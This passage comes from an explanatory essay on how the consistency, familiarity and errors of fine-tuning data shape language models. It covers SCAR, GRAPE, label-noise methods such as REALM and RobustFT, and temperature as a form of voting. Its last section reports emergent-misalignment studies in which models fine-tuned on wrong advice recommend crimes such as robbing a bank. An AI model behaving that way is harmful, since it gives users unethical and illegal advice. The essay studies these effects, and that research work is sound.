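Here p is the probability that the base model Llama 3 8B assigns to each of the answer's T tokens. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Again, a set is consistent if its perplexities are close together.

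The team then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the LIMA sets and CodeLlama-7B on the coding sets. For LIMA, the result is a win rate against GPT-4's answers, corrected for length, with Llama 3 70B as judge. For coding, it is pass@1, the share of problems solved by a single attempt, averaged over four programming languages. "Spread" in the table means standard deviation:

| Training answers | Spread of word ratio | Spread of perplexity | Average perplexity | Result (%) |
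|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIMA, human | 20.49 | 1.53 | 4.42 | 1.93 |
| LIMA, rewritten | 18.43 | 1.52 | 4.02 | 3.64 |
| LIMA, direct | 16.06 | 0.64 | 2.51 | 5.67 |
| Coding, human | 24.23 | 0.33 | 1.85 | 26.56 |
| Coding, rewritten | 8.16 | 0.33 | 1.84 | 29.82 |
| Coding, direct | 8.14 | 0.30 | 1.78 | 31.00 |

GPT-4 rated samples of the three kinds of answer as similarly helpful and correct, so better content isn't the obvious explanation. Li, Hua and colleagues conclude that, among training sets of similar quality, more consistent ones produce better models.

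I find the coding rewrites the most persuasive evidence. Wording became far more uniform, average perplexity hardly changed, and pass@1 rose by about three points on a test that runs the code and doesn't score writing style. But the improvement disappeared in a larger test with all 10,000 coding questions. Human answers gave 31.65% and rewrites 31.66%, although the rewrites were again much more uniform on both measures. Direct answers did better than both, at 35.11%. The rewrites did keep a small lead over human answers when the model had ten attempts per problem. Perhaps uniform wording helps mainly when a model has few examples to learn from.

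The LIMA results are harder to interpret because rewriting nearly doubled the win rate but barely changed either of the main consistency measures. The spread of punctuation fell from 63.7 to 10.7, but the average also fell, from 64.5 to 14.3, so most of the drop in spread comes from there being less punctuation overall.

Low answer quality could cancel the benefit of uniform wording. When the much weaker Llama 2 13B wrote the direct coding answers, their wording was as uniform as GPT-3.5's, but GPT-4 rated their correctness at 1.70, compared with 3.70 for the human answers. Fine-tuning on them gave a pass@1 of 26.42%, slightly below the result for the human set. The harm was clear when the training set covered all 10,000 questions, where pass@1 was 25.13%, six and a half points lower than with human answers.

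The same weak writer did no such damage on LIMA's prompts. GPT-4 rated its direct answers as less helpful and less correct than the human ones, but the model trained on them reached a win rate of 6.22%, higher than the model trained on GPT-3.5's better answers. A judge that gave much weight to accuracy should have scored it lower. The judge also belongs to the same model family as the writer and may favor that family's style. The win rates are therefore weak evidence that consistency makes an assistant better, and the coding results deserve more weight.

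### A ranker that selects for consistency

The team turned its finding into a selection method. It trained a small network to score each prompt and answer, using the three versions as a ladder on which direct answers should score above rewrites, and rewrites above human answers. For each such pair, the main part of the loss is

$$\max\bigl(0,\ \alpha - R(x, y_{\text{higher}}) + R(x, y_{\text{lower}})\bigr)$$

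where R is the score and α is the margin by which the higher answer should win. The network trains on a pair only if both answers pass a quality threshold. It then scores a new data set, and the developer keeps the top few per cent.

The method picked 5,000 of the 320,000 examples in an earlier Tulu mixture. A 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on them had a win rate of 5.64%, compared with 3.86% for the published model trained on the full set. With 2,500 examples, the rate was 4.08%. The researchers didn't retrain the published model, so its training settings may also have differed. When they trained the ranker on Llama 2 13B's answers and removed the quality threshold, it picked examples that were uniform but wrong or unhelpful, and models trained on those examples were significantly worse.

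Because the ladder ranks GPT-3.5's answers above human ones, a network trained on it learns to recognise GPT-3.5's style. The set it selects then resembles one chatbot's writing, which makes the set uniform as a side effect. The improvement could come from that uniformity or from the chatbot's style itself. The advantage over other selection methods shrank to between one and three points when GPT-3.5 had written the whole pool, but either explanation would lead us to expect that.

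### Familiar text as a rival explanation

Machine-written answers are also more probable under the model being trained. In the LIMA sets, average perplexity fell from 4.42 to 2.51 as the spread narrowed. The average and the spread tend to fall together because perplexity can't go below 1, and a lower average pushes the values closer to that minimum. A model may learn better from such text because less of the phrasing is unfamiliar, whether or not the answers resemble one another.

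Ren, Wu and Liu (2024), in *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*, tested this by holding the writer fixed. They had GPT-4 or Claude answer mathematics and common-sense questions and then paraphrase the answers. They sorted the versions into low-perplexity and high-perplexity sets with the same meaning. Training on the low-perplexity set produced the better model in all twelve comparisons, though once by only a tenth of a point. With GPT-4's algebra answers, Mistral 7B scored 30.3% after training on the low-perplexity versions and 23.1% after training on the high-perplexity ones. The high-perplexity paraphrases may also differ more from one another, so consistency could still explain part of the effect.

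In another test, Mistral rewrote human solutions to school arithmetic problems in its own style. Only 73.7% of the rewrites passed a correctness check, but training on those gave 51.0% accuracy, compared with 43.4% for the full set of human solutions. No stronger model was used, so the rewrites can't have added a stronger model's reasoning.

*The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit* (Zhang, Dai and Peng, 2025) tests the two explanations more directly. Its method, GRAPE, collects several models' answers to each prompt and keeps the one to which the base model assigns the highest probability. On reasoning and coding prompts, the paper compares the resulting mixture with a set written entirely by Llama 3.1 405B, the strongest writer in the pool. Training on the mixture gave better results for all four base models, by between 2.7 and 13.8 points on average. If having a single writer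 were decisive, the Llama set should have done better. The selected answers may still share a style, since the same base model's probabilities were used to select them all, but that consistency would be a by-product of selecting answers familiar to the model.

GRAPE also helped when one model wrote all the answers. The researchers drew ten answers per prompt from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model and kept the most probable one. A Mistral model trained on these answers had a length-corrected win rate of 28.1%, compared with 25.8% for one trained on an existing set of the same Qwen model's answers.

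Several papers from 2026 report that using a single writer isn't enough to ensure good results. *Learning to Learn from Context* trained students on different teachers' answers to identical prompts, one teacher per student. The students' scores ranged from 19.7 to 22.8, and the strongest teacher produced the weakest student, which had learned to reason at its teacher's length but not to perform as well. *Improving Argument Saliency Coverage in Small LLMs for Long Legal Opinion Summarization* reports that smaller students learned better from a Qwen model's summaries than from experts' summaries. The paper links this to the lower perplexity of the Qwen summaries, but that is a correlation, and the experts' summaries will have differed in other ways too.

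More familiar demonstrations are not always better. The text most familiar to a model is what it would write itself. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a base model, had it write new solutions, and trained a fresh copy of the base model on those. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average score was 29.4%, compared with 36.8% for the original data. They attribute the drop to a loss of diversity, though the model's own solutions may also have contained more mistakes. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Answer*, point out that reasoning in familiar wording can still contain a wrong step. A Qwen model trained on reasoning traces selected by likelihood alone scored 54.6% on questions that combine several facts, below the 56.2% it scored when trained on answers without reasoning. It scored 58.4% with their own method, in which a second model revised the student's drafts.

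Some developers now try to combine an expert's content with the student's phrasing. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) defines a "perplexity premium", the extra surprise per token in a teacher's correction compared with the student's own text, and rewrites corrections in the student's style before training. *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* (2026) has teacher and student take turns within one answer, with the teacher supplying the parts that carry the reasoning. It also claims that learning a foreign style is generally harmless, and often easy, for a base model, which matters for first-stage demonstrations. Ren, Wu and Liu's models had already been instruction-trained, so their results may overstate the problem for a base model. However, GRAPE's advantage appeared in base models.

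Familiarity seems to me to explain SCAR's results at least as well as consistency does. If so, asking human labellers to follow one style guide may not help, because it would make their answers more alike but no more familiar to the model.

### Robots with one teacher or six

Robotics has better data on mixed human demonstrators, because a robot either completes its task or doesn't. For *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) recorded people steering simulated robot arms. One set had 200 demonstrations of each task, all from one experienced operator. A second set had 300 of each task, 50 from each of six operators. Two of the six were experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced.

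The researchers trained robots by behavioural cloning, the robotics equivalent of SFT. One version chose each movement from the current situation alone, and another had a memory of recent steps. These are the success rates (in per cent):

| Task | No memory, one operator | No memory, six operators | Memory, one operator | Memory, six operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a can in a bin | 95.3 | 86.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
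| Fit a square nut on a rod | 78.7 | 52.7 | 84.0 | 78.0 |
| Pass a hammer between two arms | 17.3 | 11.3 | 71.3 | 65.3 |

Mixed data did worse in most cases despite being 50% larger. Skill explains some of the gap, since the single operator was an expert and two of the six were beginners. In a further experiment with the square nut, the effect of adding worse demonstrations depended on the learner. Trained on 100 demonstrations from the two best operators, the robot without memory succeeded 58.7% of the time and the robot with memory 66.0%. Adding 100 demonstrations from the two worst operators lowered the success rate to 46.7% for the robot without memory but raised it to 73.3% for the robot with memory.

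A plausible reason is that a robot without memory has no record of which operator's approach it has been following, so it may reach for the nut as one operator would and then turn it as another would. With memory, it can finish the way it started. A language model is more like the robot with memory, because each token depends on all the earlier tokens of the answer. If it opens with a numbered list in one labeller's style, it can continue in that style. So I expect differences in layout and approach to do less damage in text than the left-hand columns suggest.

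Memory doesn't protect completely, though. When robots with memory worked from camera images instead of exact object positions, their success at passing the hammer fell from 72.0% with one operator to 42.0% with six.

### When labellers follow different rules

Consistency within an answer doesn't help when writers disagree about how to begin it, and a refusal usually begins in the first few words. If seven labellers in ten refuse a borderline request and three fulfil it, as in the earlier example, a model that imitates them perfectly will comply 30% of the time, so a user who asks twice may be refused once and helped once.

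It can be worse than a coin toss, because labellers rarely receive a random sample of prompts. Suppose that 60% of the borderline requests that reached the three lenient labellers opened with a greeting, perhaps because those requests came from a different product, and only 20% of those that reached the strict seven did. If everyone wrote the same number of answers, the probability that a demonstration complies, given a greeting, is

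$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.6}{0.3 \times 0.6 + 0.7 \times 0.2} \approx 0.56$$

Without a greeting, the probability of compliance is about 0.18. A model that uses this cue has an average loss of 0.54, compared with 0.61 for one that ignores it, so training pushes the model to use it. A system that always gives the likelier response would then go from refusing everyone to following a rule that nobody at the company wrote, under which it complies with everyone who says hello and refuses everyone who doesn't.

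The cue could also be a topic, a dialect or a spelling habit. A real model may fail to learn a weak cue, or may learn one that people wouldn't think to look for, and real data contains far more possible cues than my example. Filters like AlpaGasus's, which grade one example at a time, can't catch the problem because each answer is defensible by itself. To detect it, a developer would have to give several labellers the same borderline prompts and compare their responses.

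In practice, SFT doesn't always reproduce the proportions in its demonstrations. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) describes a model trained with SFT on human-written essay feedback. Questions appeared in 27% of the human comments but 41.5% of the model's, and within each type of comment the model used a smaller, more repetitive vocabulary. The paper attributes this to SFT copying the form of teachers' comments without the judgement about when to use them. Asking a student a question differs from refusing a request, but the result is a reason not to assume that a behaviour found in 30% of demonstrations will appear in 30% of the model's responses.

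The obvious remedy is to settle the rule and correct the demonstrations that break it. A company that wants different behaviour in different products can state the applicable rule in the prompt. The entropy of the labellers' choice given the prompt then falls towards zero, so the model can no longer reduce the SFT loss by using accidental cues to predict that choice.

### The case for keeping variety

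Differences in approach can be legitimate. Two good teachers may comment differently on the same essay, and a programmer may have a reason for an unusual solution. Under SCAR's second measure, such answers count against a set of demonstrations even when they are right.

Some direct evidence suggests that mixing good styles does little harm. In *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, Ren, Chen and Liu (2025) had GPT-4o and Claude answer the same questions in several styles, and checked most of the results against known answers. They then compared training on 1,000 examples in the best single style with training on about 333 in each of the three best, for three models and three tasks. The mixture did better in six of the nine comparisons. Most differences were around a point or less. The exceptions came from a test of tool use, where the mixture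 was 2.4 and 5.7 points worse for two models and 2.9 points better for the third. Models wrote all the examples, and three styles are far fewer than forty labellers would bring. But the case for uniformity depends on a single style doing better in equal-sized comparisons like this one, and here the results were roughly even.

The single style was also chosen with hindsight. A developer would have to find the best style first, and it varied with the model and the task. Perplexity didn't reliably identify it. For Mistral 7B on arithmetic, Claude's direct answers had lower perplexity than step-by-step ones, but training on the direct answers produced a less accurate model. Ren, Chen and Liu respond with a modified perplexity, measured after showing the model one of its own answers as an example of style. But more styles weren't always better. Llama 3 scored 49.0% on the tool-use test after training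 on 6,000 examples covering all six styles, and 54.7% after training on 1,000 examples in the best style.

How much diversity uniform demonstrations remove depends on the measure. SCAR's selected answers had a lower ratio of different words to total words, but by a measure less sensitive to length, their vocabulary was about as rich as before. Li, Hua and colleagues argue that variety in the prompts matters more. Neither vocabulary measure would detect the loss of an idea, as when a set of programming answers suggests only merge sort and quicksort.

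Variety may be hard to restore once it is lost. In *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching*, post-training on human-written material generally did little to make the models' teaching more diverse. SFT did have a marked effect on essay feedback, but there the fine-tuned model overused questions. Lost variety could also matter in the preference stage, since labellers who compare four nearly identical answers can't reward an approach that appears in none of them.

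## Whether mistakes cancel out or are copied

Differences between labellers can also be useful, because when labellers make different mistakes, the majority answer can still be right. SFT alone doesn't select the majority answer, since a model that imitates perfectly reproduces mistakes as often as they appear in the demonstrations. Developers can select it through how they sample answers from the trained model, but this removes only the mistakes that most labellers don't share.

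### How a lower temperature acts as a vote

Suppose that 70% of labellers answer a question correctly and the other 30% spread evenly over ten wrong answers, at 3% each. A model that has learned these proportions and samples from them unchanged, at temperature 1, errs 30% of the time. Developers can choose a lower temperature, which makes the likelier answers likelier still. At temperature τ, the probability of answer y becomes

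$$p_\tau(y) = \frac{p(y)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{y'} p(y')^{1/\tau}}$$

A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results to sum to one. Squaring gives the right answer a weight of 0.49 and each wrong answer 0.0009, so after rescaling the model answers correctly about 98% of the time. At a temperature of zero, known as greedy decoding, the model always gives the most probable answer, which is the one the labellers gave most often.

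If the 30% of labellers who are wrong all give the same answer, its weight is 0.3² = 0.09, and the model is right only about 84% of the time at temperature 0.5. A misconception that most labellers share is worse, because lowering the temperature then makes the model less accurate. If 60% of labellers give the same wrong answer, going from temperature 1 to 0.5 cuts the right answer's share from 40% to about 31%, and greedy decoding cuts it to zero.

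Low-temperature decoding also favors the most common wording, which may not express the most common answer. Suppose 70% of demonstrations give the right answer in ten equally common wordings, each beginning with a different word, while the other 30% all give the same wrong sentence. A model that matches these frequencies assigns each correct wording a probability of 7%, so greedy decoding produces the wrong sentence, and sampling at temperature 0.5 gives a right answer only about 35% of the time. Uniform wording can therefore help even if it is no easier to learn.

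### Chess players and invented facts

*Transcendence* proves the general result. If every expert is equally likely to label any input, a model that imitates them perfectly gets the average of their scores at temperature 1, so it can't beat the best of them. At a low enough temperature, it can beat the best expert if and only if always giving its most probable answer would.

One theorem in the paper shows how different the experts' knowledge can be. Each expert is always right on their own part of the subject and guesses evenly among all answers elsewhere, and the test covers at least two experts' parts. If only one of forty labellers can answer a question with ten possible answers, and the rest guess evenly, the right answer appears 12.25% of the time and each wrong one 9.75%, so greedy decoding is always right. But the margin is only 2.5 percentage points. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5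 gives the right answer only about 15% of the time, and a model would need a great many labels to learn the difference. If the other 39 labellers lean even slightly towards the same wrong answer, greedy decoding can choose that answer instead.

To test the idea, the researchers trained three models, each with 50 million parameters, on games from Lichess, a free online chess server. The training text contained only the moves and result of each game. The first model was trained on games by players rated up to 1000, the second up to 1300 and the third up to 1500. Each then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish. At a temperature of 0.001, the first two models reached ratings of around 1500, well above any player in their training data, but the third did not surpass the players in its data.

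For the model trained on the weakest players, most of the improvement came from a small share of positions. When the temperature fell from 1 to 0.001, Stockfish's estimate of the model's chance of winning rose by only 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than five points in some positions. A weak player may play reasonably until one serious blunder, and different players make different blunders, so a vote removes many of them. Some of the benefit may have come from avoiding illegal moves, but those were the model's own mistakes, so avoiding them can't explain how it outperformed the players it was trained on.

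The researchers suspect that the third model failed because its data was less diverse. In positions that occurred at least 100 times, players' moves varied less as the rating limit rose. A player rated 1000 may play like a 1500 player who makes random errors, but a 1500 player doesn't play like a 2000 player who does, because all 1500 players fail to see certain things. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on three models, and the measure of diversity leaves out most of the middle of the game, where positions rarely repeat.

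*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* reports a more extreme result with invented facts. GPT-2 learned from 100 simulated experts who each knew 20% of the facts and had random false beliefs about the rest. With greedy decoding it answered over 80% of questions correctly, but at temperature 1 its accuracy stayed close to that of the experts. The researchers acknowledge that real non-experts often share misconceptions, so their errors are rarely independent.

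A model can also beat its best teacher without a low sampling temperature if the people who know most about a subject write more of the demonstrations on it. Suppose one labeller gets 90% of legal questions right and 50% of medical ones, and another does the reverse. Each scores 70% on an even mix. A perfect imitator also scores 70% if they share both subjects equally, but 86% if each writes 90% of the demonstrations in their stronger subject. This is a good reason to let labellers choose which prompts they answer.

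### Why more passes can copy more errors

All this assumes the model learns the overall proportions of answers. If it trains repeatedly on a limited set of examples, it can instead learn which mistake came with each prompt.

Neural networks tend to fit the common pattern first and individual errors later. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) cites two earlier studies that found this. Liu and colleagues described it in 2020. In 2022, Tänzer and colleagues found that BERT, an older language model, went through a settled period between learning the pattern and memorising the errors.

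The SFT loss helps explain the order. For a single-token answer, each example pushes up the score of the demonstrated answer in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives it. Early in training, almost every example pushes hard, so ninety sound examples with a common pattern outweigh ten unrelated errors. Suppose the model later gives the demonstrated answers 95% probability on the sound examples and 1% on the faulty ones. The sound examples then push with a total strength of 4.5 (90 × 0.05) and the errors with 9.9 (10 × 0.99), so most of the remaining push is toward wrong answers.

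Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, saw a modest version of this effect. They trained a 250-million-parameter model on ARC, a set of multiple-choice questions, with about 63% of the labels wrong. Its accuracy fell from 42.3% to 40.1% when they increased training from about nine passes through the data to about 47. In Gekhman's experiments, the damage from unfamiliar facts also appeared late, after the model had fitted those facts.

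Stopping early is therefore an easy way to limit the effect of scattered errors. It does little against a mistake that many labellers share, because the model learns that mistake early as part of the common pattern. Stopping too soon also produces a worse model if the labellers are good, as they were for InstructGPT. Training fewer parameters may help as well. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* cites Kim and colleagues (2024), who found that methods that adjust only a small part of the model are more resistant to wrong labels and attributed this to their limited capacity to memorise.

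### Flipped labels in small models

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* measured the damage on three tasks. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2, Qwen2-0.5B and Llama-2-7B to classify reviews as positive or negative, answer questions about a passage, and translate English into French. They flipped the label of a chosen share of the reviews. For the other tasks, they replaced the right answer with one from another question, or the translation with an unrelated French sentence. The test data stayed clean, and a higher score is better on all three measures:

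| Task and model | Clean | 20% wrong | 30% wrong | 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, GPT-2 | 91.33 | 90.72 | 88.82 | 75.51 |
| Reviews, Qwen2-0.5B | 94.41 | 90.71 | 81.62 | 57.72 |
| Reviews, Llama-2-7B | 94.12 | 91.62 | 95.12 | 85.13 |
| Questions, Qwen2-0.5B | 68.00 | 60.91 | 51.90 | 49.72 |
| Questions, Llama-2-7B | 85.72 | 79.00 | 52.20 | 73.93 |
| Translation, Qwen2-0.5B | 44.80 | 43.52 | 42.44 | 42.68 |
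| Translation, Llama-2-7B | 51.95 | 51.86 | 49.95 | 50.37 |

Qwen2's score on reviews fell more than the voting argument predicts. With 40% of the labels flipped, most are still right, and the researchers used greedy decoding, so a model that had learned only the overall proportions should have lost nothing. One reason may be how the researchers chose which labels to flip. In a separate test, GPT-2 scored the 75.5% in the table when they flipped the labels of examples selected for their influence on the model, and 82.3% when they flipped labels at random. But even random flips lowered GPT-2's score by nine points, so the right labels didn't simply outvote the wrong ones.

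Llama-2's results are too unstable to show a trend. It scored lower on questions when 30% of the training answers were wrong than when 40% were. On reviews with 40% of the labels flipped, three more training runs with different random seeds scored 95.7%, 83.5% and 27.2%. Because scores vary so widely between runs, the single run in the table (85.13%) is weak evidence that larger models resist errors better.

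Translation was affected least, perhaps because an unrelated French sentence contains no pattern the model could apply to other translations. The wrong answers in question answering were just as random, yet Qwen2 lost 18 points on that task. These answers often won't have appeared in the passage, and this shared feature may have taught the model to rely less on the passage.

These are small models by current standards, and each task is narrow. Random swaps may also understate the harm from human errors. The study cites Zhu and colleagues (2022), who found that BERT was robust to artificial label errors but performed much worse with realistic ones, which depend on the example being labelled.

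Ghiasvand and colleagues provide a sharper comparison, although they didn't design their experiment for this purpose. They simulated three labellers who each labelled a third of the data. One was right 90% of the time and the other two only 10%, so about 63% of the labels were wrong. On OpenBookQA, which has four options per question, the errors were spread evenly across the wrong options, and the right answer was still the most common label at 37%. On PIQA, which has two options, every error fell on the only wrong option.

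Wrong labels in the fine-tuning data lowered the accuracy of a 780-million-parameter version of Google's Flan-T5 from 71.6% to 61.4% on OpenBookQA. On PIQA, accuracy fell from 77.8% to 26.3%, where guessing would have scored 50%. The share of wrong labels was the same in both datasets, but on PIQA the model had learned to choose the wrong answer. Although the datasets also differ in other ways, this is the result that the voting argument predicts.

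### Mistakes in prompts

Mistakes in prompts do much less harm than mistakes in answers. When the noise study added typing or grammar errors to the reviews, Qwen2's accuracy stayed between 94.0% and 94.5% at every noise level. The SFT loss covers only the answer, so a model trained on misspelt prompts learns to respond to misspellings without learning to produce them.

Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025), in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, tested whether such errors could help. They combined three instruction sets, with 122,806 examples in total, and damaged from 0% to 100% of the instructions while leaving the answers intact. They damaged instructions by deleting common function words or random words, by shuffling, replacing or inserting words, or by adding misspellings. They trained four base models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, for one pass over the data.

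The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model benefited most clearly on MMLU. After training on damaged instructions only, it scored 78.6% on clean test prompts and 72.8% on damaged ones. The same model trained on clean instructions scored 78.1% and 71.4%. Most other differences were a fraction of a point, and clean instructions sometimes gave the higher score. The researchers suggest that the damage stops the model from relying too heavily on particular phrasings.

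The result is less surprising than it sounds, since base models already do well on MMLU and fine-tuning changes their scores little. Some careless prompts can still do harm. If a labeller leaves out "not" but answers the question they meant to ask, the example pairs a clear prompt with a wrong answer, and the model can learn that mistake like any other.

### Estimating who is reliable

Many data sets record who gave each label, but ordinary SFT ignores it. Ghiasvand and colleagues use it to estimate each labeller's reliability during training. Their method, REALM, assumes that labeller i either gives the answer the model would give or guesses. The probability that they choose option y for question x is

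$$p_i(y \mid x) = (1-\beta_i)\cdot\frac{1}{K} + \beta_i\,\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here π_θ is the model's probability for that option, K is the number of options and β_i is the labeller's reliability, between 0 and 1. Training raises the probability of the observed labels by adjusting the model and the β values together. β_i rises if the model can predict the labeller's answers and falls if they look random. After training, the developer discards the β values and uses the model as normal.

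Reliability determines how much each label affects the model. Compared with ordinary SFT, REALM multiplies an example's effect on the model by

$$w = \frac{\beta_i\,\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{(1-\beta_i)/K + \beta_i\,\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}$$

Suppose a labeller picks one of four options and the model gives that option only 5% probability. If the labeller's reliability is 0.9, the label has about 64% of its usual effect, so it can still correct the model. If the reliability is 0.1, the label has about 2% of its usual effect, so the model learns very little from this labeller when the label contradicts its prediction.

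Ordinary training had reduced Flan-T5 to 26.3% on PIQA, but REALM reached 76.5%. Most of the labels were wrong, so the labels alone couldn't have shown which labeller to trust. REALM could presumably identify the good labeller because Flan-T5 began with better-than-chance answers and the good labeller agreed with them. With the 250-million-parameter model, REALM reached 65.7% when the reliability estimates could change quickly but only 40.9% when they changed slowly, because the model learned the errors before the estimates could adjust.

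The researchers also tested REALM on labels from real crowd workers. For one task, deciding whether a Wikipedia comment was a personal attack, they used labels from the 150 workers who agreed least with the reference labels and the 150 who agreed most. With one label per comment, the 250-million-parameter model scored 84.7% after ordinary training and 92.4% with REALM, compared with 96.3% when trained on the reference labels. Using every available label raised REALM's score to 93.5%. An older statistical method, which estimates each worker's error rates and combines their labels before training, scored 91.6%, while taking a majority vote on each comment gave 84.9%.

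Choosing the best and worst workers exaggerates the difference that a normal team would show. When Ghiasvand and colleagues used trained raters of similar quality to label emotions, REALM made almost no difference. They also simulated labellers who each made mistakes according to a fixed rule. With five options per question, REALM still beat ordinary training by about ten points on the largest model. But the rule was different for each labeller, so their mistakes didn't agree often enough to form a majority.

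A shared misconception would be much harder to detect. The model would learn it and then rate the labellers who got the answer right as unreliable. The same could happen with a borderline request that seven labellers refuse and three fulfil, if company policy is to fulfil it. REALM also assigns each labeller a single reliability for a whole task, so it can't account for a labeller who is excellent on one subject and careless on another.

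REALM's greatest limitation is that it needs a fixed list of possible answers. It could work for decisions such as whether to refuse, but not for written demonstrations, because there is no obvious way to define a random guess at a whole essay. The researchers also have not tested it on models larger than 780 million parameters.

### Letting the model check its own labels

*RobustFT* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2024) checks each example separately, without needing to know who wrote it. The model to be fine-tuned first answers every prompt directly, then answers again by reasoning step by step and reviewing its reasoning. A checking step compares both answers with the label, keeps the example if they agree, and marks it as suspect if they don't.

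For each suspect example, the method finds the most similar trusted ones, three by default, and gives them to the model as context for a new answer. A reviewing step combines this answer with the earlier reasoned one to produce a replacement label. The method then keeps the half of the replacements with the highest model confidence, measured by the average negative log probability of the tokens in the new answer. Finally, it fine-tunes the model with ordinary SFT on the trusted examples and the remaining replacements.

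With Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, accuracy (in per cent) depended on the share of wrong training answers as follows:

| Training | 30% wrong | 50% wrong | 70% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.3 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
| Ordinary SFT | 59.5 | 47.5 | 37.3 |
| RobustFT | 68.2 | 68.0 | 67.6 |

Wrong answers were more damaging in ordinary SFT than in the reasoning experiments, where training on wrong solutions did little harm. MMLU has four options per question, so if the errors were spread evenly, the right answer was the most common one even when 70% of the answers were wrong. The model still got steadily worse after only two passes over the data. With answers this short, it seems to have copied many of the errors instead of averaging them out.

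RobustFT prevented the damage, and both the checking and the selection mattered. Without the checking step, accuracy with 30% of the examples wrong was 65.3%, no better than with no training. When the method kept every replacement instead of only the more confident half, accuracy was 65.7%. A simpler approach, having the model select its training examples, gave 59.1%, slightly worse than training on all the faulty data.

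When 30% of the answers were wrong, RobustFT scored about nine points higher than ordinary SFT but only about three points higher than the untrained model. Its scores barely changed as the share of wrong answers rose to 70%. This suggests that much of what the model learned came from its own answers, with the labels mainly confirming them.

That works when the model can already answer most of the questions correctly, as Llama could on MMLU. It is poorly suited to demonstrations meant to teach something new. A base model asked about a company's refund policy may give the same plausible but wrong answer twice, and RobustFT would then mark the labeller's correct answer as suspect.

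## What share of bad examples changes general behaviour

Most sets of demonstrations contain some bad answers among many good ones, whereas the insecure code that caused emergent misalignment in GPT-4o was all bad. Results differ on how large the bad share must be before a model behaves worse on subjects the bad answers didn't cover. Researchers have reported effects at 25% in one experiment and 75% in another, but none at 90% in a third. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the type of flaw, the good examples mixed in and the questions used to test the model.

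### Training sets that are wrong throughout

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), compared the widest range of flaws. The researchers had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of eight fields: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. For each question, GPT-4o also wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. The obviously wrong answers were often cartoonish, such as telling someone never to see a doctor, while the subtly wrong ones had more technical detail. The researchers added sets of secure and insecure code, then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set.

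They tested the copies with 44 questions. An answer counted as misaligned only if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical. Training on correct answers never produced misalignment. Wrong advice produced similar amounts of it in every field, and more than insecure code did. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice began with robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

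Models trained on subtly wrong advice gave slightly more misaligned answers than models trained on obviously wrong advice. The grading may explain the difference, because the researchers classed absurd answers as incoherent instead of misaligned, and the models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more absurd answers.

The team had told GPT-4o to write the wrong answers, so the fine-tuned models might have picked up traces of that instruction. But training the reasoning model o3-mini by reinforcement learning, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers, also caused broad misalignment. A reward carries far less information than a written answer, so traces of the instruction are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

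Results vary more in other models. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports misalignment rates for Qwen2.5 of 21.7% after training on bad medical advice, 13.9% after risky financial advice and 6.4% after advice on extreme sports, with hardly any after insecure code. The sports advice was the most openly harmful of the four, so how harmful a dataset looks is a poor guide to how much it will change general behaviour. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found a consistent effect in only two of twelve open models, both very large. Most models learned the narrow task before they became misaligned, and stopping training early usually avoided the misalignment while keeping over 90% of the task performance.

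### Mixtures of good and bad answers

Wang and colleagues next varied the proportion of correct and wrong answers in training sets of 6,000 examples each. Insecure code caused only mild misalignment when it made up 75% of a set that was otherwise secure code. Subtly wrong health advice caused misalignment when it made up 25% of the set, though the team did not present 25% as a safe limit.

Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, also fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples. Each set covered code, finance, health or law, and 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of its answers were correct. The incorrect answers were obviously wrong in code, and either obviously or subtly wrong in the other fields. A model judge graded each fine-tuned model's answers to questions in its field, and separately scored its answers to general questions for harm.

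The researchers describe the result inconsistently. In the abstract, they write that 10–25% wrong data dramatically degrades performance in the field, but not moral alignment. In the discussion, they write that dangerous and misaligned answers rise by an order of magnitude with the same share of wrong data. But in the results section, they call the effect of 10–25% wrong data insignificant on both measures.

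The paper's tables support its results section. When 10% of the training code was wrong, the judge rated 3% of the model's code as poor or dangerous, compared with 4% for GPT-4o before any fine-tuning. The judge rated none of the finance or health answers as poor or dangerous when 10% or 25% of the training answers were wrong.

The judge gave far fewer top grades after fine-tuning. In finance, it rated 89% of the original GPT-4o's answers "excellent", compared with 16% after training on a set with 10% obviously wrong answers. But the figure was 17% when half the answers were wrong, so the errors can't explain most of the drop. Fine-tuning on this data may have lowered the grades whether or not the answers were right. Checking this would require a model fine-tuned only on correct answers, but the "100% correct" point on the paper's graphs shows GPT-4o without fine-tuning.

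There are other reasons for caution. The published table of moral scores for health repeats the finance figures row for row. The correct and incorrect labels came from three experts according to the methods section, but from OpenAI according to the limitations section. Two of the three authors work at Invisible Technologies, which sells data and training services to AI developers, so they have a commercial interest in the claim that small amounts of bad data are ruinous. That doesn't make the tables wrong, but the errors in the abstract and discussion would help the company.

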